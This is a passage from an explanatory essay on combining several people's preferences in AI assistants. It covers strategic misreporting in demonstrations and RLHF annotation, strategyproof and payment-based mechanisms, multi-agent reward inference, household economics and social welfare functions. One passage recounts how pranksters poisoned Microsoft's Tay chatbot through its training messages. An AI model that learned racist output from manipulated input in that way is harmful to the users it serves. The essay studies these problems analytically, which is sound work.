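With several features, a person usually can't produce exactly the right combination, because they have to move through a real environment. Fickinger and colleagues' solver looks for the possible demonstration whose features come closest. It represents a demonstration by how often the person takes each action in each situation at each step, and requires these frequencies to be consistent with how the person moves between situations. This is a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which computers can solve quickly. However, the liar needs to know what the others have shown. The closest features also aren't always the most valuable to the liar, because the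 solver gives errors in every feature equal weight, even features the liar doesn't care about.

The earlier of the two papers tested the method in a five-by-six grid, with three features and 40 steps. Fickinger and colleagues gave the strategic person weights of (0.9, 1, 0) on the features and paired that person with one of two others. The honest demonstration was best for the strategic person when the other person's weights were (1, 0, 0), but the solver found a better one when they were (0, 0, 1). So whether someone benefits from lying can depend on who else is teaching the system. The simulated people had a solver and full information, so the experiment doesn't show how much real people would misrepresent their preferences.

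### Evidence from people who know an algorithm is watching

The best evidence comes from personal recommendations, where people don't compete. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player, recruited 750 people to use it and analysed the behaviour of 657. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions. Before the second, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest neither. The player actually chose every song in these sessions at random, so the groups differed only in their beliefs about the algorithm.

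People who thought the algorithm tracked likes and dislikes used those buttons for 11.7 songs on average, against 6.4 for people who thought it tracked listening time. The listening-time group also gave 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes on average than people who received no information, even though its instructions never mentioned likes. This is some evidence that people weren't just doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

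The researchers also told half of all participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end. This group used 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the other half, and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. They seem to have given up some listening to teach the algorithm faster.

In a survey afterwards, one participant said they gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they wanted to hear similar bands. Others said they withheld likes from songs they enjoyed so the platform wouldn't play too many similar ones. ChatGPT classified about 47% of answers as describing clear attempts to steer real platforms, but that figure had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across ten runs.

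These people were mostly trying to help an algorithm serve them, much as the person in the office-supplies game made one item of each kind to teach the robot, so the study can't show how many would mislead a system in a way that left someone else worse off. It found that ordinary users change their behaviour according to how they think a system learns, which they would also have to do to compete for its help. Cen and colleagues leave experiments on real platforms to future work. They also cite a theoretical model by Haupt and colleagues in which people accentuate how they differ from other groups, and minorities are particularly affected.

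Fickinger and colleagues cite Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016, as a real case in which users influenced a shared system in conflicting ways. Tay was supposed to learn to converse from the messages it received, but in less than a day pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues point out that the pranksters knew they were training a system, wanted something that other users and Microsoft did not, and sent messages that were both extreme and numerous. The extreme messages resemble the demonstration of 1.4 in a system with no cap.

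They also suggest that the problem would not have occurred if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where abusive messages have consequences. This is plausible, but nobody tested it, and people at work write with their colleagues and employers in mind, so their messages may not show their real preferences. The pranksters, on the other hand, may have shown quite accurately what they wanted Tay to say. If so, a system that elicited everyone's honest preferences would still have had to decide how much weight to give the pranksters' preferences.

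### Making demonstrations matter to the demonstrator

The work-account idea illustrates Fickinger and colleagues' main proposal. In Gibbard's setting, people care only about the outcome of the vote. But somebody who demonstrates by doing a real task also has to live with the result of the demonstration. A nurse who takes a bad route through the hospital to mislead a delivery robot still has to walk it. Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism "collegial" if people get enough of their reward through their own actions. Person i then maximises

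β × (reward from i's own demonstration) + (expected reward to i from what the system does next).

Here β is the weight a person puts on their own demonstration. It is unrelated to the β that measures consistency in the noisy-choice model.

Suppose each demonstration is a single action, and rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M. A person who lies, by demonstrating an action that isn't one of their favourites, gives up at least 1 unit of reward, which is weighted by β. The system's response is worth between 0 and M to them, so lying can improve it by at most M. Both bounds hold for any rule the system uses to choose its response, so if β > M, lying always leaves the person worse off.

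Fickinger and colleagues state the same bound for demonstrations with many steps, without giving a proof, and define M as the limit on the reward for one step. It can't be right in that form. A lie may still cost only 1, but over T steps the system's response can be worth up to T × M. The condition should therefore be

β > T × M.

Here is a case where their bound fails. There are ten steps, each worth 0 or 1, so M = 1. A person with β = 2 values three courses of action, A, B and C, at 10, 9 and 0, and everything else at less than 10. The system copies whichever course of action most people show, with ties going to C. If two other people show B and C, the person's options are:

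| Shows | Value of demonstration | System does | Value of system's action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest) | 2 × 10 = 20 | C | 0 | 20 |
| B | 2 × 9 = 18 | B | 9 | 27 |

Lying is better here. If the other two had both shown C, the system would do C regardless, and showing A would be better, 20 to 18. So no demonstration is best in both situations, even though β is greater than M. When β is above 10, showing A is always best.

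Equally good demonstrations cause another problem, which no value of β can solve. Suppose a person values both A and B at 10. If the others show A and C, the person should show A to stop C from winning the tie. If they show B and C, the person should show B. The best choice depends on what the others show, so the mechanism isn't straightforward. Both choices are honest, though, and the earlier paper counts people as truthful whenever they show any of their favourites. The corrected bound still guarantees honesty by that standard.

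When rewards aren't whole numbers, a person may lose much less than 1 by lying. Fickinger and colleagues replace the condition with β > M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between a person's best reward and any lower one. For long demonstrations, M and γ again have to refer to totals. In the housemates' case, there is only one choice per evening. The first housemate loses 0.2 by showing B instead of A, and the assistant's choice can't be worth more than 0.6, so β has to exceed 0.6/0.2 = 3.

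One way to increase β is to let people demonstrate more often. In the earlier paper, each person chooses for T rounds and lives with the results, and then the robot chooses once. If the first housemate misleads the assistant on three evenings, they lose at least 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, which is the most they could gain from the assistant's single choice. Misleading it on more than three evenings can therefore never benefit them, however large T is, as long as the other housemate doesn't react to the misleading choices. Fickinger and colleagues suggest recording each person's most common choice and holding a vote among these. To change their recorded choice, a person would have to lie on about half the evenings, so seven evenings of demonstrations are enough to keep the first housemate honest.

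But an assistant that has learned the housemates' preferences will probably choose for more than one evening. If it chose every evening for a year, a lie could be worth 365 times as much, and by the same argument the assistant would need about six years of demonstrations. Collegial mechanisms are more practical where people still do most of the work themselves and the system helps only occasionally. They don't suit chatbot annotation, because annotators usually gain nothing from the answer they mark as better, so their β is close to zero.

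Even a weight too small to guarantee honesty can reduce the temptation to lie. Both papers consider three people voting among three options, where the option with most votes wins and ties are broken at random. Each person's utilities add up to 1. Voting for a second choice can help only if the other two people vote for one's second and third choices. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 on average, whereas voting for the second choice makes it win. Write u₁ and u₂ for the person's highest and second-highest utilities. Lying pays if

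βu₂ + u₂ > βu₁ + 1/3.

A person with utilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 does better by lying at β = 0, where lying yields 0.4 and honesty yields 1/3. At β = 1, honesty is slightly better, yielding 0.83 compared with 0.8 for lying.

The later paper reports that the share of possible utilities for which lying can help a person falls from 1/3 at β = 0 to 1/9 at β = 1. The earlier paper gives the difference between these shares as 1/9. Calculating the areas from the inequality gives a share of 1/(3(1 + 2β)), which agrees with the later paper and makes the difference 2/9. The share is about 1.6% at β = 10 and never reaches zero, because some people's first and second choices are almost equally good. These are shares of the space of possible utilities, and real people's utilities may not be spread evenly over it.

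The later paper also varied β in a grid simulation with one honest person and one strategic person. Once β rose above about 100, the strategic person's best demonstration was honest, and total utility from the robot's behaviour increased significantly.

### What guaranteed honesty costs

When demonstrations have no consequences of their own, a designer who wants people to be honest has to change the rule for combining their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that learn a separate linear reward function from each annotator's comparisons and then combine these functions. A method is strategyproof if each annotator does best by answering honestly, whatever the others do.

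They first showed that two existing methods are not. Suppose one annotator values only humour and another values only detail. Answer a scores 0.5 on both, and answer b scores 0.75 on humour and 0 on detail. If both annotators are honest, a totals 1 and b totals 0.75, so a wins. But the first annotator can pretend to dislike detail as much as they like humour. Their reported value for a then drops to 0, which lowers a's total to 0.5, and b wins.

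The same lie works against a method that maximises the lowest utility, because such a method rewards people for seeming badly off. If the second annotator values humour and detail at one half each, the lowest utility under honest reports is 0.5 for a and 0.375 for b, so the method picks a. After the lie, the lowest utility for a is 0, and the method picks b.

One liar can do much more damage than this. Suppose many people each gain a little from answer a, and their combined gain equals the largest gain that any one person may report. An annotator who slightly prefers b can claim to care as much as possible about a feature of b that matters to nobody, such as its layout. The system then picks b, and total utility falls from almost the maximum to almost nothing.

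Strategyproof methods prevent this, but Kleine Buening and colleagues used Gibbard's theorems to prove that with k people, these methods can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable total utility. Suppose ten people each have a different favourite worth 1 to them, share a second choice worth 0.99, and care almost nothing for anything else. The shared second choice gives a total of 9.9, while letting one person choose gives about 1. A vote between two options fixed in advance helps only if the shared second choice is one of them, which is rare when there are many options. The housemates had the same problem with plan B, but here the loss grows with the size of the group.

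To do better, a designer has to assume more about the preferences or the options. Using the median is a well-known example. If three people want the household robot to spend 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 of its time in the kitchen, the average is 0.47, and the third person can raise it to 0.53 by claiming to want 1. The median stays at 0.4 whether they claim 0.8 or 1. They could move it only by claiming to want less than 0.4, which would make things worse for them.

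Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the median to the weights in people's reward functions. Their method estimates each annotator's weights, with a margin of error, and takes the median for each feature separately. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward within those margins. They assume that the system can set each feature without affecting the others. The choice for each feature is then whether to have as much of it as possible or as little, and the sign of the median gives the majority's answer. With only two options per feature, Gibbard's theorems no longer rule out a majority vote that gives people no reason to misreport their preferences.

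Honesty would be exactly optimal if the system knew the reported weights. In practice it has to estimate them from n comparisons per person, and random errors can make a small lie worthwhile. With d features, the possible gain from lying is at most proportional to √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The constant also depends on how well a person's comparisons cover everything the system might do, and not only its best behaviour, because a lie could push the system anywhere. The loss of welfare has a bound of order

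√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving out the coverage terms. Keeping the second part constant as the group doubles in size takes four times as many comparisons from each person.

The first part comes from using the median instead of the average. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that the two converge as the number of people grows. This is true if people's weights are spread symmetrically around their average, but it can fail badly otherwise. Suppose three housemates each own a poster and must decide which to hang in the hall. Each would gain 3 if their own poster were hung and lose 1 for each of the others that was.

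| Decision | Utility of each housemate | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Hang none | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| One housemate decides | 3, −1, −1 | 1 |
| Hang all three | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |

The median weight on every poster is −1, so the median rule hangs none of them, although everybody would prefer all three to none. Adding more people in the same proportions doesn't change this, because the median stays at −1 and the average at 1/3.

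*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar rule in a different way. It assumes linear utilities and considers all the choices between two actions that a system will face in use. Each person votes on each choice, and the system counts only the direction of the vote, so nobody gains by claiming to care more. Honest voting is always best because a person's utility is a sum over the choices, and their vote on each one can only move the outcome toward the action they vote for. This rule would also reject the three posters, since each loses by two votes to one. The paper guarantees the best outcome when everybody has identical preferences, which is weaker than guaranteeing that the system never chooses something everyone thinks is worse.

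They also show that letting a randomly chosen person decide is strategyproof, and that a single model can reproduce the expected effects of this method by giving different answers with suitable probabilities. This method would hang one poster and achieve a third of the best total, which is exactly Kleine Buening and colleagues' limit for three people.

More generally, Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a strategyproof system as one that offers each person a menu and gives them their favourite item on it. The menu may depend on what others report, but nobody can improve their own menu by changing what they report. Finding a complete list of the rules that work this way for all preferences is a long-standing open problem.

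### Paying people to be honest

If people can pay, the system can put prices on the menu. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists, each person pays for the loss that their preferences cause to everyone else. Suppose the housemates value the plans in pounds, at 6, 4 and 0 for the first and 0, 4 and 6 for the second. If the assistant considered only the second housemate, it would choose C, worth £6. The first housemate therefore faces these prices:

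| Plan | Worth to first housemate | Price: second's loss compared with C | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £6 | £6 | £0 |
| B | £4 | £2 | £2 |
| C | £0 | £0 | £0 |

The first housemate can still get A by exaggerating, but doing so is no longer worthwhile. The amount left over is always the two housemates' total value minus £6, and the first housemate can't affect the £6. Each person therefore wants the system to maximise total value, which restores the shared goal of a one-person assistance game.

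The second housemate also pays £2. The £4 has to go to someone other than the housemates, since refunds that depended on people's reports could bring back the incentive to lie. So the housemates get an evening worth £8 to them but give up £4. The method also treats willingness to pay as a measure of utility. If the second housemate valued the plans at £0, £40 and £60 only because they earned more, plan C would win with £60 against £44 for B. Fickinger and colleagues make the same objection to voting schemes in which people pay to express stronger preferences.

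*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes work by Sun and colleagues that adapts the VCG payment rule to training a language model on several people's reward functions. Kleine Buening and colleagues designed their median method to avoid payments, which they consider impractical in many real applications. But developers already pay annotators, and the survey also mentions older ways to pay for honest opinions when there is no correct answer to check. Bayesian truth serum, for example, rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Such a bonus can make careful answers worthwhile for someone with no stake in the result, but an annotator who wants to change how a widely used chatbot talks about politics may care far more about that than about the bonus.

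Another possible reward is influence. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), a platform collects feedback repeatedly and adjusts how much each worker's answers count, so that truthful workers gain more influence or payment in the long run. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe an earlier method by Hao and Duan that finds the most accurate annotator over time and adjusts everybody's weight accordingly. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that most incentive schemes assume hired professionals, and proposes instead to filter and weight feedback from ordinary users, using known differences in quality between models as a check. These methods make most sense when there is a better answer that a careful person would recognise. When housemates choose music for a shared kitchen, one who honestly dislikes what everybody else enjoys could look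 inaccurate and lose influence.

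## Whose preferences does behaviour show when people act around one another?

People can mislead an assistant without trying to, because they adjust to one another. Suppose the housemates chose their own plans for a year before they got the assistant, and settled on B every evening because neither would give in to the other's favourite. The assistant then analyses each person's records separately. Each housemate had B 365 times, so under the noisy-choice model both seem to strongly prefer B. This does no harm while both are at home, since B has the highest total. But when the second housemate goes away for a week, the assistant keeps offering B to the first, who would rather have A.

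The assistant wrongly treated each evening as one person's free choice among three plans, even though neither housemate could have had their favourite without the other's consent.

### Behaviour as moves in a game

Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning tries to correct this by treating everybody's behaviour as moves in a game. Person i's reward, Rᵢ, now depends on what everybody does. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (2025), for example, learns a separate reward function for each participant and keeps track of who did what, which matters when people have different roles, such as cooks sharing a kitchen. Most methods also need an assumption about how people respond to each other. The usual one is that they are in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody could gain by changing only their own behaviour. For a single decision this means

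Rᵢ(i's action, others' actions) ≥ Rᵢ(any other action by i, others' actions).

Many reward functions satisfy this. Suppose the two housemates each name a plan, and they stay in, which is worth 0 to both, unless they name the same one. If they both name B every evening, the assistant can conclude only that each likes B at least as much as staying in, since that is enough to make B an equilibrium. The records fit two people who love B, two people with opposite favourites, and even two people who both prefer A, because neither can get A by naming it alone.

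Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with a game about two hunters. Suppose each gets a payoff of 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare, and 0 if they hunt different animals. If they always hunt stag, an observer learns only that neither would gain by switching to hare alone. The same behaviour fits a game in which each would lose 10 if both hunted hare. If they always hunt hare, the observer can't tell that both would gain 2 by switching to stag together. An assistant could be most useful in this case, because it could coordinate the switch.

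Noise helps a little. In a quantal response equilibrium, everybody follows the noisy-choice model, and the utility of an action is its average over what the others might do. Suppose one hunter has β = 0.5 and the other β = 1. The first then hunts stag about 78% of the time and the second about 89%. Let x be what a hunter gains by choosing stag rather than hare when the other hunts stag, and y what they gain by choosing hare when the other hunts hare. If the observer knows both values of β and knows that the hunters have the same payoffs, the two percentages give

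0.89x − 0.11y = log(0.78/0.22) / 0.5 ≈ 2.53

0.78x − 0.22y = log(0.89/0.11) / 1 ≈ 2.09.

The solution, x ≈ 3 and y ≈ 1, is correct, but it doesn't show whether the hunters do better when both hunt stag or when both hunt hare. If we add 5 to whatever each hunter gets when the other hunts hare, x, y and everybody's behaviour stay the same, but hunting hare together is now worth 6 to each hunter, which is more than hunting stag together.

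In any game with a single decision, adding a number to person i's reward that depends only on what the others do changes the value of all of i's options equally, so i's choices stay the same. Behaviour in these games therefore doesn't show how much people gain or lose from what others do, which an assistant has to know to choose for all of them. In longer games, people may reveal some of this by trying to influence each other. Freihaut and Ramponi conclude that rewards are generally not identifiable without further assumptions. The amount of data their guarantees require also grows with the number of combined actions, which is 1,024 for five people with four actions each.

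### When the rewards are identifiable

Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, found exact conditions for games between two players in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Both players follow the noisy-choice model with the same known β. The payoff from each pair of actions is a weighted sum of d known features, and the system has to find the weights. For each action a of the first player,

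log(how often they pick a / how often they pick action 1) = β × (average payoff of a − average payoff of action 1),

where the averages are over the other player's choices. The second player's choices give similar equations with the sign reversed. If the players have m and n actions, there are m + n − 2 equations altogether, all linear in the weights. Liao and colleagues proved that the weights are unique if and only if d of these equations are independent. Two players with five actions each supply eight equations, too few for 25 unrelated payoffs but possibly enough for up to eight features. The system can then estimate how often the players choose each action and find the weights by least squares.

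The zero-sum assumption fits two firms competing for the same customers better than it fits housemates. If one player's gain is always the other's equal loss, their utilities always sum to zero, and a utilitarian assistant has no reason to prefer one outcome to another. The assumption also fixes how one player's utility compares with the other's. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) estimates β along with the rewards, but its version for longer games takes the length of the weight vector as known, so the unit of utility is still assumed.

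Other recent papers try to recover less. *MA-UITD* (2026) looks for rewards compatible with the observed behaviour and doesn't claim to find the true ones. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) tries to preserve how players respond to each other, and shows that observing one fixed pair of strategies may not be enough even for that. Compatible rewards can be good enough to predict what a group will do, but they are a poor basis for adding utilities, because two sets of rewards that predict the same behaviour can have different best outcomes, as in the hunters' case.

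People may not be in equilibrium. *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games* (Salonia, 2024) models people who choose the action that would turn out best for them if everybody else chose it too. Suppose a round of washing-up is worth 2 to each of two housemates, and doing it is a burden of 3. A housemate who considers only their own round would lose 1 by doing it, but one who imagines both of them doing a round weighs a benefit of 4 against a burden of 3, and so does the washing-up. A system that assumes equilibrium would infer that this person dislikes washing up less than they really do, or that they are doing it out of affection.

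### What economists infer from households

Economists have a similar problem with couples, since surveys often record what a household buys but not who benefits. The collective household model, which the economist Pierre-André Chiappori introduced in 1988, assumes that a couple's decisions are efficient: no alternative would be better for one partner without being worse for the other. It doesn't specify how they bargain. Such a couple usually behaves as if it were maximising

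μ × u₁ + (1 − μ) × u₂,

where μ, between 0 and 1, measures the first partner's bargaining power. Efficiency rules out some outcomes that equilibrium allows, such as two hunters who both go on hunting hare when stag would be better for each.

With the housemates' utilities, this formula selects B if μ is between 1/3 and 2/3, A if it is higher and C if it is lower. After a year of B, the assistant still can't tell whether the housemates have similar power and opposite tastes or both love B. To find out, it needs something that changes their power without changing their tastes or options, which economists call a distribution factor. Suppose the first housemate starts paying most of the rent, and the evenings change from B to A. Two people who loved B would have kept choosing it, so the change suggests that they had been compromising.

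In the simplest version of the model, each partner cares only about their own consumption and leisure. An efficient couple then acts as if it first divided its income by a "sharing rule" and each partner spent their own share. Chiappori showed that researchers can recover this rule, except for a constant, if they observe how each partner's working hours vary with both partners' wages and with other income. For instance, if the household gets an extra £100 a week and one partner cuts their hours by as much as a single person would after getting an extra £60, then 60% of the extra money seems to reach that partner. The change in hours doesn't show how the couple divided the money they already had.

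*Intrahousehold Inequality* (Chiappori and Meghir, 2014) uses data on consumption as well as work. It helps to observe goods that only one person uses, such as clothing, or how much each person eats. *Individual Level Inequality* (2026) describes three ways to recover people's preferences and shares: studying how demand responds to small changes in prices and income, testing which divisions are consistent with a household's choices, and assuming that certain preferences are similar across people. Studies using these methods find that a sizable part of overall inequality arises within households. *The Economics of the Family* emphasises that what researchers can test depends on the data. If prices don't vary, for example, they have to rely on differences in income and distribution factors.

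A home assistant will rarely have records of wages, rent and clothing. Even if it did, it couldn't tell from them who gains more utility, because the sharing rule is in pounds and the preferences that come with it only rank each person's options. Using μ itself is also risky, because an assistant that adopted the household's own weights would go on favouring whichever housemate had been better at getting their way. Deciding whether anyone should count for more is part of choosing a welfare function, and it can't be done by measuring bargaining power.

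### Caring, malice and envy

Many people also care how things go for those they live with, which complicates adding utilities even if the assistant knows them exactly. Let s₁ and s₂ be the housemates' private interests, meaning how good an outcome is for each apart from any feelings about the other. Suppose the first cares about the second but not the other way round:

u₁ = s₁ + 0.5 × s₂ and u₂ = s₂, so u₁ + u₂ = s₁ + 1.5 × s₂.

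The second housemate's interests now count one and a half times as much as the first's. Suppose B is unavailable one evening, A is worth 0.6 to the first housemate's private interests, and C is worth 0.5 to the second's. A gives the larger private benefit, but the sum of utilities is 0.6 for A and 0.75 for C, so the assistant picks C. The first housemate still prefers A, by 0.6 to 0.25, and would have got it by caring less about the second.

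Rescaling can increase the difference. If the designer requires the weights in each person's utility to add up to one, u₁ becomes ⅔s₁ + ⅓s₂, and the second housemate's interests count twice as much as the first's. Without rescaling, a person's interests in a larger group get a weight of 1 plus the total concern that others have for them. If a couple who give each other's interests a weight of 0.5 share a flat with somebody who has no such ties, each partner's interests get a total weight of 1.5 and the third person's get 1.

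People call this double counting, and it isn't obviously a mistake. If the first housemate really is happier when the second is, then the 0.25 they get from C is a benefit like any other. But double counting means popular people do better under the utilitarian rule than unpopular people with the same private interests.

Hostile feelings have the opposite effect. In the table, u₂ is still s₂.

| First housemate's attitude | u₁ | Sum of utilities |
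|---|---|---|
| Caring | s₁ + 0.5s₂ | s₁ + 1.5s₂ |
| Malicious | s₁ − 0.5s₂ | s₁ + 0.5s₂ |
| Very malicious | s₁ − 1.5s₂ | s₁ − 0.5s₂ |
| Envious, when worse off | s₁ − 0.5(s₂ − s₁) | 1.5s₁ + 0.5s₂ |

Malice reduces the victim's weight. If it is strong enough, the weight becomes negative, and the assistant would make the second housemate's evening worse even if this did nothing for the first's private interests. Envy here means minding only when the other person is better off. It gives the envious housemate three times the other's weight until the envious one catches up, and then has no effect. Under the maximin rule, envious people are more likely to get priority because envy makes them look worse off, while people who care about somebody who is doing well are less likely to get it.

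Even mild malice can add up. If n people each have a coefficient of −0.2 towards the same person, that person's weight is 1 − 0.2n, which is zero for five people and negative for six. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses Bernard Williams's example of a prejudiced majority that finds the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable. If the majority is large enough, adding utilities favours removing the minority.

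### Which preferences to leave out

Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding utilities, didn't accept this consequence. In an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he proposed excluding "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" from the sum. He argued that utilitarian ethics rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another out of spite. A spiteful person's other preferences would still count. This would set the three hostile attitudes in the table to zero and leave the caring one unchanged.

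The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin went further in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, which are about one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which are about what other people should get. A white applicant to a segregated law school might have a personal preference for segregation because it improves their own chances, or an external one because they despise black people. Dworkin thought only personal preferences should count, since otherwise a person's prospects would depend on how much others liked or respected them. His rule excludes kind preferences about others as well as malicious ones. Chang notes that Harsanyi later agreed, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng also argues that social evaluation should ignore people's concern for the welfare of others, whether altruistic or malicious.

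Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped to develop assistance games, brought the question to AI in *Human Compatible* (2019). He restates the book's first principle in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, saying that a machine's only objective should be to maximise the realisation of human preferences. Read literally, this includes malicious preferences, but in the book Russell cautiously agrees with Harsanyi that designers may give no weight to a wish for others to suffer.

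The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected to Dworkin that leaving out external preferences is undercounting, because somebody whose strongest wishes concern other people would have less say than somebody who thinks only of themselves. Dworkin answered that "double counting" only summarised his argument, which was that utilitarianism holds that everybody's preferences matter equally, so it can't be neutral towards a Nazi's preference that Jewish people's preferences should matter less. Chang doesn't think this is strictly a contradiction, because a utilitarian can believe that a political view is false and still count the satisfaction people get from it. The argument also doesn't cover somebody who simply likes their own relatives best, since favouritism isn't a theory. Chang would exclude such preferences anyway, because they conflict with equal concern for everyone.

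Some utilitarians would exclude nothing. J. J. C. Smart argued that no pleasure is bad in itself, and that we dislike sadism because of the harm it does, which the sum already includes. R. M. Hare thought that no real hatred was strong enough to outweigh its victims' suffering. Chang replies that the combined hatred of enough people could outweigh it, even if no one person's hatred does. Discounting malice without excluding it only raises the number of people needed to cancel the victim's interests. Halving the coefficient of −0.2 would raise that number from five to ten.

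A rule that removes all concern for others can remove too much. Dworkin wanted to disregard even a preference for having less so that others can have more. Chang objects that a planner who followed this rule would treat the time environmentalists spend recycling as a distortion to correct. Chang's rule counts what people want for their own lives, even when their reasons are moral, and excludes what they want for other people's lives.

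### Telling the motives apart

All these proposals require the system to know why somebody prefers an outcome, and behaviour often doesn't show this. Suppose the housemates can have only A or C, worth 0.6 and 0 to the first housemate's private interests and 0 and 0.6 to the second's. Then s₂ = 0.6 − s₁, and a malicious first housemate has

u₁ = s₁ − 0.5 × (0.6 − s₁) = 1.5s₁ − 0.3.

The constant doesn't affect choices, so this person chooses exactly as a self-interested person with one and a half times as much at stake would. A caring housemate has u₁ = 0.5s₁ + 0.3 and seems to have half as much at stake. When people's interests are opposed, the assistant would therefore overestimate the strength of a malicious housemate's preferences, underestimate that of a caring housemate's, and give the malicious one more weight.

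To separate them, the system needs to see choices that affect the other person but leave the chooser no better off. Economists have designed such choices. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes money-burning games, in which some people pay to make others worse off. If somebody pays £1 to destroy £5 of another player's money, and we measure private interests in pounds, their coefficient must be −0.2 or lower. But housemates rarely face such choices, and once they knew that the assistant ignored malice, they would have a reason to hide it.

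A designer could instead exclude preferences by whose life they concern rather than by motive. The system would first learn how each person's choices depend on features of their own life, such as noise in their room, and on features of other people's lives. It would then drop the preferences about other people's lives before combining the rest. Leaving other people's lives out of the model from the start would be worse. A housemate who turns the music down because the other is asleep would seem to like quiet music, and the assistant would keep it quiet even when that housemate was alone.

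This works for what happens in somebody else's room, but not for what people share. Music in the kitchen affects both housemates, so if the first objects to the second's music there, the objection may come from the noise, resentment, or both. Dworkin faced the same problem with public displays of pornography. According to Chang, he seems to have counted people's objections in that case because nobody could separate their moral disapproval from their personal taste.

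## Should the system add utilities, protect the worst-off or follow another rule?

Suppose an assistant serves three people and must choose one of three options for all of them. It knows how much utility each person would get from each option, measured on a common scale with a meaningful zero, and none of the three wishes the others harm.

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Sum | Lowest | Product |
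|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 9 | 1 | 19 | 1 | 81 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 | 4 | 100 |
| Z | 7 | 7 | 2.5 | 16.5 | 2.5 | 122.5 |

X is the best option under the utilitarian rule, Y under maximin, and Z under Nash welfare with baselines of zero. Watching the three people for longer wouldn't resolve this difference, because the rules give different results from the same facts.

### The power family

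All three rules belong to one family. For each option, the system calculates

sum over people of wᵢ × uᵢ^ρ / ρ

and picks the option with the highest score. The weight wᵢ says how much person i counts, and ρ controls how much extra concern goes to people who are badly off. At ρ = 1 this is the weighted sum of utilities. As ρ approaches 0, it ranks options by the weighted sum of log uᵢ, which with equal weights gives the same order as the product. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches maximin. Ding and colleagues used the same formula to decide whose preferences to ask about, with accuracy in place of utility.

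A small gain for a person with weight w and utility u counts in proportion to w × u^(ρ−1). With equal weights, a gain for Person 3 under option X counts the same as one for Person 1 at ρ = 1, nine times as much at ρ = 0, and 81 times as much at ρ = −1. With these weights, X wins when ρ is above about 0.37, Y wins when it is below about −0.57, and Z wins in between. Values of ρ above 1 favour people who are already well off. *Optimal Voting* (2026) uses the family to compare voting rules and includes the extreme case where only the best-off person matters, but mainly to illustrate unfairness.

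*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof by Cyrus Cousins that only this family satisfies a short list of axioms. One axiom is that multiplying everyone's utilities by the same number should not change the ranking. Adding the same number to everyone's utilities can change it. For example, if all nine utilities in the table rise by 10, Nash welfare switches from Z to X. According to a table in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024), a designer who can compare people's utility gains and levels but has no natural zero for utility can use only the sum, the minimum or the maximum.

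### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The most influential argument for adding is the theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues restate it for AI systems in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Suppose each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so that a utility function Uᵢ represents them. Suppose the system's preferences also satisfy the axioms, with utility function U. And suppose the system respects unanimity, so that it prefers x to y whenever everybody does. If people also agree about the probabilities, then

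U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x),

with weights that are the same for every x.

The proof is easiest if unanimity also covers indifference. When everybody is indifferent between two options, so is the system. Its utility can then depend only on the list of people's utilities, so we can write it as f(u), where u is the list. Now take a gamble that gives the list u with probability p and the list v otherwise. Because the system follows expected utility theory, it values the gamble at p × f(u) + (1 − p) × f(v). But the people's own expected utilities from the gamble are pu + (1 − p)v, so the system must also value it at f(pu + (1 − p)v). Therefore

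f(pu + (1 − p)v) = p × f(u) + (1 − p) × f(v).

Only weighted sums of people's utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice, satisfy this for every gamble. If people's utilities can vary independently, unanimity also rules out negative weights.

The three options show how rules other than adding utilities can conflict with two conditions. Option Z gives each person the average of what X and Y give them, so everyone is indifferent between Z and a coin toss between X and Y. A system that respects this indifference must rate Z equal to the toss. If it also follows expected utility theory, it rates the toss halfway between X and Y, so it can't rate Z above both. Nash welfare does rate Z above both, so a system that uses it must violate one of the two conditions. A weighted sum never rates Z above both, whatever the weights. For example, if Person 3's weight rises from 1 to more than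 8/3 while the others' stay at 1, the best option changes directly from X to Y.

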